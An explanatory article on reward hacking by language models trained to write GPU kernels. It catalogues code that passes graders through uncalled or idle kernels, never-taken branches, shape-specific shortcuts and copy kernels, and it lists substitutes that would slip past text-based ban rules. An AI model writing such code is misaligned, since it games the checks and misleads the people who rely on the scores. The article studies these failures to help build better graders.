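# Dead code as reward hacking: generated programs that define a required component but never use it

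## What is dead code, and how can it earn a reward?

Dead code is code that never runs, or that runs without affecting the program's result. It can earn a reward when a language model writes a program and an automatic grader scores it. Some tasks require the program to contain a certain part, called the required component. If the grader checks only that this component appears in the text and that the output is right, the model can define the component, never use it, compute the output another way, and still get the full score. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing the task that the reward stands for. Most of the evidence comes from attempts in 2025 and 2026 to have models write GPU code, so general claims about the problem rest largely on that one field.

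### A kernel that nothing calls

Layer normalization is a routine step in neural networks. It takes each row of a table of numbers, subtracts the row's mean, divides by the row's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a task supplies the ordinary library version and asks for the same computation in a hand-written GPU function, called a kernel. Here is one possible answer:

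```python
import torch.nn as nn
import triton
import triton.language as tl

@triton.jit
def layer_norm_kernel(x_ptr, w_ptr, b_ptr, y_ptr, n, eps, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    row = tl.program_id(0)
    cols = tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    mask = cols < n
    x = tl.load(x_ptr + row * n + cols, mask=mask, other=0.0)
    mean = tl.sum(x, axis=0) / n
    diff = tl.where(mask, x - mean, 0.0)
    var = tl.sum(diff * diff, axis=0) / n
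    w = tl.load(w_ptr + cols, mask=mask)
    b = tl.load(b_ptr + cols, mask=mask)
    y = diff / tl.sqrt(var + eps) * w + b
    tl.store(y_ptr + row * n + cols, y, mask=mask)

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, n):
        super().__init__()
        self.norm = nn.LayerNorm(n)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.norm(x)
```

The upper half is a real kernel that loads a row, computes the mean and variance, and stores the normalized values. But the entry function, `forward`, never launches it. Instead, `forward` passes the input to `nn.LayerNorm`, the library's own implementation, and returns the result.

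The program passes two checks even though its kernel contributes nothing to the output. The first is a surface check, which tests whether a component appears in the program text, not what it does. Here it searches for `@triton.jit`, the marker that opens every kernel of this type, and finds it. The second is an output test, which runs the program and the library version on the same random inputs and compares the results. The results agree on every input because both versions call the same operator with the same weights.

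The example simplifies a real one reproduced in *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a layer normalization program whose kernel satisfies a search for `@triton.jit` but is never used. In the default training mode, the program also skips the real computation, which inflates its measured speed. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) still has a separate class of rejected submissions for kernels that `forward` never invokes.

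### Kernels, Triton and PyTorch

A kernel is a small function that a GPU runs in many copies at once, each on its own piece of the data. Most people who build neural networks never write one. They use PyTorch, a Python library whose operators launch kernels that specialists have already written and tuned. A hand-written kernel can still be faster, for instance when it fuses several operations into one and so avoids writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back.

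Triton is a Python-like language for writing such kernels. The decorator `@triton.jit` marks a function for compilation to GPU code but doesn't launch it. Launching the kernel takes a separate line, roughly `layer_norm_kernel[(rows,)](...)`, where the square brackets hold the number of copies to run. The program above has no such line. Triton compiles a kernel when a program first launches it, so it never compiles this one, and running the program would never reveal an arithmetic mistake in the kernel's body.

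Good kernels are scarce, which is one reason developers turn to training by trial and error. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compares two public datasets. The Python part of one large code collection holds about 96 million samples, while KernelBook, which pairs PyTorch programs with Triton code, holds 18,162. A model therefore has few examples to imitate, but a computer can compile, run and time a candidate kernel without human help, which is enough to produce a score.

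### From a score to a training signal

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the variant that scores answers with a fixed checking function instead of a second neural network trained on human preferences. The simplest such function gives a set score to an answer that passes and zero to any other.

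For kernels the score usually depends on speed as well. Tehrani and colleagues start from a rule that gives zero to a program that fails to compile or returns wrong values. A correct program with speedup *s* over the baseline receives

$$\sigma(1 + s - 1.8), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so that a program exactly as fast as the baseline scores about 0.55 and one twice as fast about 0.77. No term in this formula refers to the code that did the computing. A program that merely matched the baseline by calling the library would earn the same 0.55 as a genuine kernel of equal speed, and Tehrani and colleagues therefore add separate checks that can set the reward to zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, used a plainer rule, which pays 1 if the tests pass and a rule-based check accepts the code as Triton.

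Several of the systems in this field turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or with a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the method judges each against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, and $A_i$, its advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update. Suppose one of four programs scores 1 and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by *n* − 1) is 0.5, so the passing program gets an advantage of +1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the one that passed and less likely to write programs like the others. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on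 how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If the passing program has the idle kernel, it still gets +1.5.

### KernelBench and fast_p

Much of this work reports results on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task gives the model a PyTorch class named `Model`, which is the reference implementation, and functions that generate inputs of a fixed shape. The model must return a class named `ModelNew` that produces the same outputs, preferably faster.

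| Level | Tasks | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | Single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a layer normalization |
| 2 | 100 | Short sequences, such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation function |
| 3 | 50 | Whole networks, such as AlexNet |

The grader runs both classes on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then times each class over 100 trials, after three warm-up runs, and divides the reference's mean time by the new program's to get the speedup. The headline metric combines correctness and speed:

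$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right).$$

fast_p is the share of tasks on which the generated program is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference. If 60 of 100 programs are correct and 25 of those beat the reference, fast_0 is 60% and fast_1 is 25%. Scores have risen since the benchmark appeared, at least on Level 2, the middle level. DeepSeek R1 had the best fast_1 on that level in the original single-attempt test, at 36%, and *iCoder-27B* (2026) lists 47% for Gemini 3.5 Flash from the paper's own runs. The comparison is rough because the two setups may differ in hardware and prompts.

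How much the layer normalization program above would gain depends on *p*. The program runs the same operator as the reference, so its speedup is about 1.0. It counts in full towards fast_0, but whether it counts towards fast_1 depends on timing noise, and a threshold of 1.2 would normally exclude it. A stricter threshold therefore gives some protection against programs that merely repeat the reference, though it would also exclude a genuine kernel that only matches the library's speed.

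### What "no effect" means

Writers on compilers use "dead code" for several situations. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) divide it into unreachable code, which can never execute, and unused code, which the program defines or executes without using the result. A function that nothing calls counts as unused code, though it never executes either. The layer normalization kernel is such a function. It would be unreachable code if `forward` launched it inside a branch whose condition is always false. If `forward` launched it, ignored its output and returned `self.norm(x)`, the kernel would run on every call, but its result would go unused.

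For grading, the difference between these situations matters less than what they have in common, and a definition in terms of behaviour captures that. Take a program *P*, a component *c* and a set of inputs *X*. Replace *c* with a stub, a function that accepts the same arguments and does nothing. The component has no effect on *X* if

$$P(x) = P_{c \to \text{stub}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

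Removing the code inside the example's kernel doesn't change the program's output, meaning the values it returns, for any input. The definition of dead code fits a remark by Chen and colleagues that removing such code doesn't change a program's functionality. A kernel whose result the program discards still takes time to run, so removing it may well change the program's speed.

The definition has to specify a set of inputs, *X*, because a kernel can affect the output for some inputs and not others. A program might launch its kernel only for rows longer than 4,096 numbers and use the library for the rest. If every test has short rows, the kernel has no effect on the tests, but it does affect the output for longer rows. Widening *X* to all possible inputs would remove the ambiguity, but it would require deciding whether two programs are equivalent, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that no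 general procedure can do this. Particular cases can still be easy. In the earlier example, it is enough to notice that the kernel's name occurs only once, at its definition.

The definition is also narrower than "does none of the required work". Suppose `forward` computes the answer with PyTorch and then launches a kernel that only copies it into the tensor that `forward` returns. Replacing the kernel with a stub that does nothing would leave that tensor unfilled, so by the definition the kernel has an effect, even though it performs no normalization. A stub that passed its input straight through would leave the output unchanged, so whether the kernel counts as having "no effect" depends partly on the choice of stub. The copying kernel is closely related to dead code and exploits the same weakness in the grader.

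### Why the output cannot settle it

The task requires the program to compute its answer in a particular way, but an output test checks only the answer. Some prompts state this requirement explicitly. The prompt in *DRTriton* (2026) requires exactly one function with the `@triton.jit` decorator and limits the entry function to preparing tensors, launching the kernel and returning the results. `return self.norm(x)` clearly violates that prompt but still returns the right numbers.

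Adding output tests does not reveal dead code, because they check only what a program returns for given inputs. A program that uses a correct kernel and one that defines a kernel but calls the library instead compute the same function, apart from rounding, so they receive the same verdict. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs were enough by also running 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs. The 50 that passed on all five inputs passed on all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. This is good evidence that five inputs catch bad arithmetic, but it is irrelevant to programs that get their results from the library. If anything, the program that uses its kernel is more likely to fail, since it may add numbers in a different order from the library and must stay within the grader's numerical tolerance.

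The text search also shows that the file contains a kernel. But a program can contain a kernel and give the right output without using the kernel, so a grader meant to verify that the kernel produced the output has to test for that.

The first kernel reward in *iCoder-27B* left this gap open by accepting any program that produced correct numbers and contained a Triton kernel. During training, the model began to write programs that left the work to existing library operators behind a nominally Triton wrapper. Other programs launched a copying kernel of the type described above. Neither kind is strictly a case of an uncalled kernel, but both passed the same two checks.

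How much a program can delegate to library calls without breaking the rules depends on the task. KernelBench's prompt lets the model replace some operators and leave others unchanged, so a Level 3 program with one custom kernel and a dozen library calls is legitimate. *iCoder-27B* makes the same distinction between KernelBench and tasks that require all computation to happen inside Triton kernels. Layer normalization, a Level 1 task, has only one operator to replace, so a program that leaves it unchanged breaks the rules.

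### Dead code without gaming

Dead code is common even in programs that nobody wrote to fool a grader. Chen and colleagues report that over 45.3% of the Java code in CodeNet, a large collection of submissions to programming-exercise sites, contains some. The share is probably higher than in maintained software because nobody reviews those submissions, and a single unused variable is enough to count. Still, the figure suggests that dead code is not suspicious in itself. In one of their examples, the programmer put quotation marks around a variable's name by mistake, so the program stored the name as text instead of the variable's value, and the variable went unused.

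Dead code in kernel programs can also have innocent causes. A model that revises a program over several attempts may leave an old, unused kernel in the file alongside its replacement. A program may also have a fallback branch for input shapes that the tests never include. In neither case does the program earn a reward for work it did not do. Dead code counts as gaming here only if the task required the component that has no effect and the program scored as though that component had done its job.

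That test doesn't depend on intention, which would rarely be clear from the program text. Tehrani and colleagues call a kernel that is defined but never invoked a "forgotten kernel", which sounds like an oversight, but they list it among six types of hack that they observed, along with kernels whose output the program ignores. A single forgotten kernel could be a slip or a habit that training has strengthened, but the reward and the resulting update are the same in both cases.

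## What forms can a component without effect take?

The forms range from a required component that never starts to one that runs on every call and contributes to the output, but only after a library operator has already done the work. Tehrani and colleagues sorted the hacks they observed while training GPT-5 to write kernels into six types, and most of the names below are theirs. Their list comes from one project and may be incomplete, and the language model they used as a judge had an extra label for unfamiliar hacks. The forms below are ordered by how much of the component runs, and the code examples are shortened versions of the published ones.

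### Library calls with an idle kernel, or none

The crudest type, the baseline kernel, may contain no custom kernel at all. The entry function calls the library operator and returns the result, here for an LSTM, a standard layer for processing sequences:

```python
def forward(self, x, h0, c0):
    output, state = self.lstm(x, (h0, c0))   # PyTorch's own LSTM
    return output
```

This program passes the output test but fails a search for `@triton.jit`. Most of the other types rely on a similar library call but also include a kernel that helps them pass the search.

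An early case appears in *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPUs. The task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The generated program created and applied PyTorch's ReLU inside its entry function, which earned the reward for a correct answer at a speedup of 1.0.

A forgotten kernel is defined but never called. Its definition includes the decorator, so the program passes the search for it. The layer normalization program in the previous section contains a kernel of this type. In Tehrani and colleagues' example, the unused kernel is for positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each item's position in a sequence.

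*Kevin* contains a variant in which an entire class is idle:

```python
class ModelReLU(Module):
    ...                       # forward() launches a CUDA kernel

class ModelReLU(Model):       # Model is the reference implementation
    pass
```

Python lets a program define the same name twice, and the later definition replaces the earlier one. A program can define `ModelReLU` with a `forward` method that launches a kernel, then reassign the name to the reference implementation, so a grader that loads `ModelReLU` gets the reference implementation under a new name. This variant would pass a stricter text search than a kernel that no code launches, because the file contains both the kernel and the code to launch it.

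### An idle kernel with an inflated speed

A program that only calls the library runs about as fast as the reference. The layer normalization program that Liu and colleagues reproduce also leaves its kernel unused, but it gets around this limit on speed by branching on a flag named `self.training`.

Every PyTorch network carries this flag because some layers behave differently while a network is learning. Dropout, for example, sets random values to zero only then. The flag is true for a newly built network and stays true until someone switches the network to evaluation mode. It concerns the small network in the test, not the training of the language model that wrote the code. Layer normalization gives the same result in both modes, so a branch on the flag has no mathematical purpose here. In outline:

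```python
def forward(self, x):
    if self.training:         # true by default
        return x              # no normalization
    return self.norm(x)       # PyTorch's operator
```

The line `return x` stands for any code path that skips the computation. If the grader times the network in its default mode, it measures a function that does almost nothing.

The trick works only if the grader checks outputs in one mode and times the program in another. A grader that used the same mode for both would normally reject the unnormalized numbers. The gain can be large under the basic reward that Liu and colleagues use, which gives 1 for a correct program plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. Without a check for hacks, a program with an idle kernel beside a plain library call would score about 2, and one that also skipped the work could score as much as 4.

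### Branches that never run

In a ghost optimization, the entry function does mention the kernel, but only in a branch that the program never takes. The example from Tehrani and colleagues concerns attention, the operation with which a language model weighs the parts of a text against each other:

```python
def forward(self, q, k, v):
    if self._ext is None:     # always true
        return library_attention(q, k, v)
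    return triton_attention(q, k, v)
```

A search for a call to the kernel finds one here. The code also looks like an ordinary precaution, since many programs check whether an optional extension has loaded before using it. To recognize the problem, a reader has to know that `_ext` never holds anything.

*Kevin* has a relative of this type in which the program does try the kernel:

```python
try:
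    return cuda_relu(x)       # faulty kernel
except Exception:
    return torch.relu(x)      # PyTorch's operator
```

If the CUDA code raises an error, for instance because it doesn't compile, the program falls back to PyTorch for the answer and passes. A kernel that runs to the end but returns wrong numbers raises no error, so the fallback doesn't run and the program fails the output test.

### A working kernel for shapes that nobody tests

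The most striking branch of this kind comes from a model that nobody had trained for the purpose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, gave seven commercial and open models the standard KernelBench prompt. One Level 1 task asks for ReLU on a table of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. The prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs, and that function draws every number between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5's program took advantage of this, in outline as follows:

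```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
        return x                            # no computation
    return fast_relu.fast_relu_cuda(x)      # a correct kernel
```

The program passed the standard tests with a speedup of 374, the highest in the evaluation. By a rough calculation, no kernel that did the computation could come close. The table holds about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading and writing it once each moves nearly 13 gigabytes. At the memory bandwidth that Zhang and colleagues give for their GPU, 4.8 terabytes per second, that takes at least about 2.7 milliseconds. Returning `x` moves none of that data. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of the inputs, the correct answer became zero everywhere, but the program still returned its input and was off by as much as 1.0.

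Testing with inputs of another shape would not have exposed the shortcut, because any other shape goes to the working kernel. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of deliberate hacking and argue that the model included the kernel to pass such tests. The numbers in the guard must come from the prompt, since nothing about ReLU requires 4,096 rows. The model's reason for including the kernel is less certain, because a programmer who specialized a function for one shape would also keep a general version.

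A correct kernel that runs only for inputs outside the test set is a component without effect under the previous section's definition, as long as the set of inputs is the test set. It would not count as dead code by a compiler's standard, because the program can reach the branch and would return the kernel's result. The test set is the right choice for judging a score, because the score depends only on those inputs.

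A component that no test reaches doesn't by itself make a program a hack. A legitimate program might contain both a general kernel that the tests never reach and a kernel tuned for the tested shape. The tuned kernel does the required work, so the score is deserved. In GPT-5.5's ReLU program, no kernel does any work on the tested shape. This category therefore includes code that could run in principle when the tested path avoids the required component altogether.

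Specializing for a shape is common and legitimate in GPU programming. In another task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop with a fixed length of 64 because the network had 64 channels. The fixed length lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in fast registers, and the program ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. This program is correct for any values in a table of that shape, whereas the ReLU shortcut is wrong whenever a table of its shape contains a negative number.

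Skipping work can be legitimate too. In one Level 2 task, the reference multiplies matrices, reduces each row to its largest value, and then subtracts the row's mean. Each row now holds a single value, which equals its own mean, so the subtraction always gives zero. The final activation function maps zero to zero, so the matrix multiplication has no effect on the output. GPT-5.5 returned a table of zeros, which is correct for every input, and recorded a speedup of 34. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a fault in the task and exclude it, along with two others of the same kind.

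GPT-5.5's kernel for cumulative products is harder to classify. Each output is the product of all the numbers up to that point in a row of 32,768. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops as soon as the running product reaches exactly zero. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so rounding brings the product to zero within about 150 steps, and more than 99% of the loop never runs. The 4.3x speedup therefore depends on the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues count the program as a hack, but the case for that is weaker than for ReLU, because a product that has reached zero stays there whatever finite numbers follow. Only a later infinity or undefined value would make the answer wrong.

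### Kernels that run without contributing

A program can also launch its kernel on every call and still get nothing from it. In the type that Tehrani and colleagues call unused output, the program ignores what the kernel computes:

```python
features, state = self.lstm(x, (h0, c0))
scores = triton_linear(features, self.fc.weight, self.fc.bias)
return state[1]               # scores goes nowhere
```

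The kernel does perform a matrix multiplication, and a search for an unconditional call to it finds one. But the function returns part of the LSTM's internal state, which the library has already computed. For this to pass the output test, the reference must return the same state, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the multiplication. The kernel could multiply by the wrong matrix and still pass every test.

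A no-op kernel goes one step further, because its result does reach the output. It applies an operation that cannot change anything:

```python
x = triton_add(x, torch.zeros_like(x))
y = triton_multiply(y, torch.ones_like(y))
```

This program would pass a check that traces the returned value back to a kernel call, as well as one that looks for arithmetic inside the kernel. Adding zero and multiplying by one introduce no rounding error, so these operations cannot make the program fail the output test. They do slow it down, because each operation reads two full tables from memory and writes a third, and the program must first create the tables of zeros and ones.

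The identity kernel drops the pretence of arithmetic and copies a finished result:

```python
output, _ = self.gru(x, h0)   # PyTorch's own recurrent layer
return triton_copy(output)
```

This type also passes a search that traces the returned value back to a kernel call. The copying kernels in the first iCoder-27B reward, described in the previous section, are an example. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe that system in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, whereas Tehrani and colleagues started from GPT-5. Both teams saw the same trick despite using different models and training setups, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either model.

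Whether a no-op or copying kernel counts as having an effect depends on the choice of stub. Replacing either type with a stub that returns its main input unchanged also makes the program faster, since the kernel only added memory traffic to a library call that had already produced the answer. A forgotten kernel does not slow the program in this way. There would therefore be no reason to launch a no-op or copying kernel in a program optimized only for speed, and these types make sense only where a grader requires more than a definition.

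### Lazy optimization

Some kernels are genuine, correct and necessary to the output, yet do almost none of the work. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization: the model writes a kernel for a trivial part of the task and leaves the costly part to the library. In their example the kernel sums values across channels, and PyTorch does everything else. A program of this type reads, in outline:

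```python
y = self.torch_layers(x)      # nearly all of the running time
return triton_channel_sum(y)
```

Replacing the summing kernel with one that passes its input through changes the output, so the kernel has an effect by the definition in the previous section and isn't dead code. But its effect on speed is negligible. Liu and colleagues measure this with the profiling ratio, which divides the GPU time spent in the generated kernels by the program's total GPU time. In a contrasting program, where the model had fused most operations into its own kernels, those kernels took 86.15% of the GPU time.

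For the lazy program, Liu and colleagues put the kernel's share of GPU time at 0.014% but give the ratio as 0.0014, which is 0.14%, so one of the two figures is off by a factor of ten. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because even at the higher figure, a kernel that took no time would make the program only about 0.14% faster.

Liu and colleagues treat lazy optimization as a separate problem from reward hacking. That seems right for KernelBench, which permits partial replacement, and a lazy program's measured speedup of about 1 accurately reflects how little it improves. Still, a small local rewrite may lift the speedup just above 1, which is enough to count towards fast_1. In a task that forbids delegation, the same program would break the rules.

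A low share of GPU time also doesn't prove that the model avoided the hard part. Even the program with the 86.15% share left a convolution to the library. Liu and colleagues saw their model try to write convolutions in Triton during training, but it struggled to match NVIDIA's highly tuned library for such operations. If one convolution takes up most of a network's running time, leaving it to the library may be the best way to make the program fast. A high share doesn't prove that a kernel is useful, since an identity kernel that copies a very large table can take more GPU time than a genuine kernel that sums a small one.

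The table arranges the forms by how much of the kernel runs during the tests.

| Form | Does the kernel run? | Does its result reach the output? | Does it do the required work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline kernel | No, and the program may not contain one | No | No |
| Forgotten kernel | No | No | No |
| Ghost optimization | No | No | No |
| Working kernel behind a shape check (the ReLU case) | Only for untested shapes | Only for untested shapes | Only for untested shapes |
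| Faulty kernel with a library fallback | It fails to compile or stops with an error | No | No |
| Unused output | Yes | No | No |
| No-op kernel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identity kernel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lazy optimization | Yes | Yes | A trivial part of it |

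## Why does training push models toward such code?

Calling a library operator is much easier than writing a correct kernel. If the reward for success is the same either way, the library call will usually get a higher reward on average, because it almost never fails. Requiring the program to contain a kernel barely changes this, since an unused kernel doesn't have to work. Most of the evidence that training favours such programs comes from three projects that trained models to write GPU kernels in 2025.

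### A reward that looks for Triton

AutoTriton, published in July 2025, is a model with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 14,102 worked examples. In the second, they applied GRPO to a set of 6,302 tasks with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if is\_Triton and test\_passed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

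A linter, which checks source text against fixed rules, tests the first condition. The second is the usual output test. Li and colleagues added the linter check because a model could otherwise pass the output test trivially by answering in plain PyTorch. The reward has no term for speed.

To measure the linter's effect, they trained a version without it and counted the programs that lacked `@triton.jit` on Level 1 of KernelBench and on TritonBench-T, a set of 166 tasks modelled on PyTorch functions.

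| Version of the model | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any Triton training | 66 | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the linter | 18 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning with the linter | 5 | 6 |

The second and third rows matter more for the question of cause than the difference between the last two, which Li and colleagues stress. After supervised fine-tuning, the model left out the decorator in only 4 of the 100 Level 1 programs. Reinforcement learning on the output test alone raised that number to 25, so the reward moved a model that already wrote Triton back towards plain PyTorch. The counts are small enough that a difference like 4 against 6 could be chance, but the rise from 4 to 25 probably isn't.

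The experiment doesn't show whether the linter led to kernels that do any of the computation, because an uncalled kernel has the decorator too. The last two rows differ by 19 Level 1 programs, some of which may have been PyTorch programs with a kernel definition added. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They show a program for a convolution followed by a ReLU and a bias, in which the model defined a kernel but never called it. They describe low-quality implementations as very common in all the models they tested, but they don't say how many kernels went uncalled.

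### A group of eight answers

A small example shows how GRPO treats such programs under AutoTriton's reward. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one prompt. Six are honest attempts at a kernel, and one of these passes. The other two define a kernel, never call it, and return the library's result, so both pass. The linter accepts all eight. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, which gives

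$$\text{mean} = \frac{3}{8} = 0.375, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484.$$

(This standard deviation divides by *n*. Dividing by *n* − 1, as in the earlier group of four, would shrink every advantage by about 6% and change no sign.) Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing one gets about −0.77. The average over the six honest attempts is therefore

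$$\frac{1.29 - 5 \times 0.77}{6} \approx -0.43,$$

while the two programs with uncalled kernels average +1.29.

Training reinforces the genuine kernel that passed as strongly as each of the fakes. But a line that launches a kernel appears in all six genuine attempts, and the five that failed count against it. A line such as `return self.norm(x)` appears only in programs that passed. This is a simplification, because training works on whole sequences of text and its effect on one line depends on the context, but on balance the update makes launching a kernel less likely and calling the library more likely.

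When rewards are 0 or 1, the average advantage of any kind of program is its pass rate minus the group's pass rate, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. How strongly training favors dead code therefore depends on how often honest attempts succeed. In the next table, the number of uncalled kernels stays at two while the number of honest successes varies.

| Honest attempts that pass (of 6) | Average advantage of an honest attempt | Advantage of an uncalled kernel |
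| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 | −0.43 | +1.29 |
| 3 | −0.26 | +0.77 |
| 5 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

A program that uses its own kernel never gets a higher reward than one that calls a library instead, because the library call always passes. If both pass, the reward is the same, so the model has no reason to prefer either approach. A habit of leaving kernels uncalled would survive that stage of training.

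Training can push a model toward uncalled kernels only if the model sometimes writes one, but this doesn't have to happen often. If one program in a hundred has an uncalled kernel, about 8% of groups of eight programs will contain at least one, and a training run covers thousands of groups.

### Weak models and hard tasks

The top row of that table matches an explanation in *Kevin*, the July 2025 paper on CUDA kernels. Its early experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, which often copied or called the reference implementation and failed to learn the task. According to the paper, when a model cannot produce correct kernels, the hacked programs are probably the only ones with a positive reward, and the normalization in GRPO then reinforces them disproportionately.

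The arithmetic bears this out. Suppose only one of *n* programs scores anything, and its reward is *r*. The mean is *r*/*n* and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{n-1}/n$, so its advantage is

$$A = \frac{r - r/n}{r\sqrt{n-1}/n} = \sqrt{n-1}.$$

Normalizing rewards within a group cancels out the size of a lone reward. If a hack is the only program in a group of eight that scores, its advantage is about +2.65, whether it earned a full score or a tenth of one. In groups of 16, the size *Kevin* used for single-attempt training, the advantage is about +3.87. Reducing the reward for suspicious programs would therefore achieve little on prompts where nothing else scores.

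*Kevin* reduced the problem by starting from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which wrote correct kernels often enough for training to reinforce them. On Level 2 tasks, however, the larger model still turned to lazy optimization, fusing simple operations such as ReLU and leaving the convolution to PyTorch. Much stronger models have also hacked their rewards. Tehrani and colleagues compiled their list of six hacks while training GPT-5.

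AutoTriton reports a similar result. When Li and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the average reward still rose clearly, but they report severe reward hacking, with most programs resembling their example of the kernel that is never called. The starting model had solved only 10% of Level 1 tasks in a single attempt, against 29% after supervised fine-tuning, so honest attempts had little chance of earning the reward. Of these papers, AutoTriton comes closest to showing the calculation above in practice. However, it gives no count, and the same passage also mentions programs that fall back on plain PyTorch, so the share with an uncalled kernel is unclear.

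### Paying for speed

Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding fast programs might counter this, but leave the idea to future work. It is reasonable because a program that calls the library normally can't run faster than the library itself. But it helps only if the model can write kernels that are faster than the library.

*Kevin* scores a correct program at 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, and an incorrect one at zero. Without further checks, a program with an uncalled kernel would run at the library's speed and score 1.3, while a genuine kernel that runs half as fast would score 0.8. If the one honest success in the group of eight scores 0.8 and the two uncalled kernels score 1.3 each, the honest success gets an advantage of about +0.66 and each uncalled kernel about +1.54. Under the plain pass-or-fail reward all three had the same advantage, so in this example the speed term makes the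 reward favor the uncalled kernels.

Slow but correct kernels are common. AutoTriton's programs were correct on 36% of Level 1 tasks but faster than PyTorch on only 10%. On tasks where the library is already well tuned, a model may spend much of its training writing kernels that earn less from the speed term than calling the library would. Once it can write a kernel with a speedup of 1.5, that kernel scores 1.8, which is more than it would get by calling the library.

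### Banning words

*Kevin* mostly relied on text rules to stop the hacks. For each of the three programs in the previous section, it banned the words that had revealed the hack, and any program containing them scored zero. The last column below gives a substitute that each rule would miss. These substitutes are illustrations, and *Kevin* doesn't report that its model found them.

| Hack | Banned text | Substitute |
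| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the PyTorch operator into the entry function | `torch.nn`, `torch.nn.functional` | `x.clamp(min=0)`, which computes ReLU |
| Falling back to PyTorch when the kernel raises an error | `try`, `except` | An `if` whose condition is always true |
| Inheriting from the reference implementation | `pass` | A class body that holds only a text string |

The first rule cannot have been as literal as it sounds, because a PyTorch network normally inherits from `torch.nn.Module`, as the paper's own showcase program does, and the prompt allowed `torch.nn` for parameters, containers and initialization. After the trouble with Level 2, the authors tightened the rule to reject any PyTorch functional operator. That would stop many library calls, but Python code can also make one without a function name to search for, such as by writing a matrix multiplication as `a @ b`.

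Rules like these don't require the program to use its kernel. A ghost optimization doesn't need `try`, and a program can ignore its kernel's output without using `pass`. The ban on library operators matters most because these hacks must get the answer from somewhere other than the kernel. If the ban covered every operator, a program that never called its kernel would earn nothing, since it would have no other way to compute its result. However, the ban also rejects programs that sensibly leave a convolution to the library. Banning `try` and `pass` can reject legitimate programs too, as both are ordinary Python.

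Even a complete ban on operators would not block every shortcut. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, for instance, calls no operator on the tested shape. *Kevin* also reports a fault in KernelBench's grader that no text rule could have fixed. The grader ran the reference first, and the generated program could then receive the same piece of memory for its own output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that filled in only part of its output would then pass. Running the generated program first fixed this.

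Each rule blocks one easy way to earn reward but leaves the advantage formula unchanged. If the model sometimes writes another easy program that the rules allow, that program now gets the positive advantage. AutoTriton's linter, for example, eliminated the reward for plain PyTorch, but plain PyTorch with an unused kernel could still earn full reward. *Kevin* reports a related failure when programs received partial credit merely for compiling or running. The model began to produce kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

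### Before and after fine-tuning

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the programs that several models wrote before and after fine-tuning. Its checker looks for two faults. A program is syntactically invalid if it has no Triton kernel. It is functionally invalid if it has one but leaves the core computation to PyTorch, returns fixed constants, or otherwise fails to implement the operation. The checker detects the second fault using a linter, which also checks that the program calls its kernel, and a language model that judges the code.

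They applied this to AutoTriton and to the model that Fisches, Paliskara and colleagues (2025) describe in *KernelLLM*. After fine-tuning, both models wrote more valid code, but also a much higher proportion of functionally invalid code. Both shares can rise because the share of programs without any kernel falls, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a model that used to answer in plain PyTorch now adds a small, useless kernel, its programs move from having no kernel to being functionally invalid, even though they delegate as much work to PyTorch as before.

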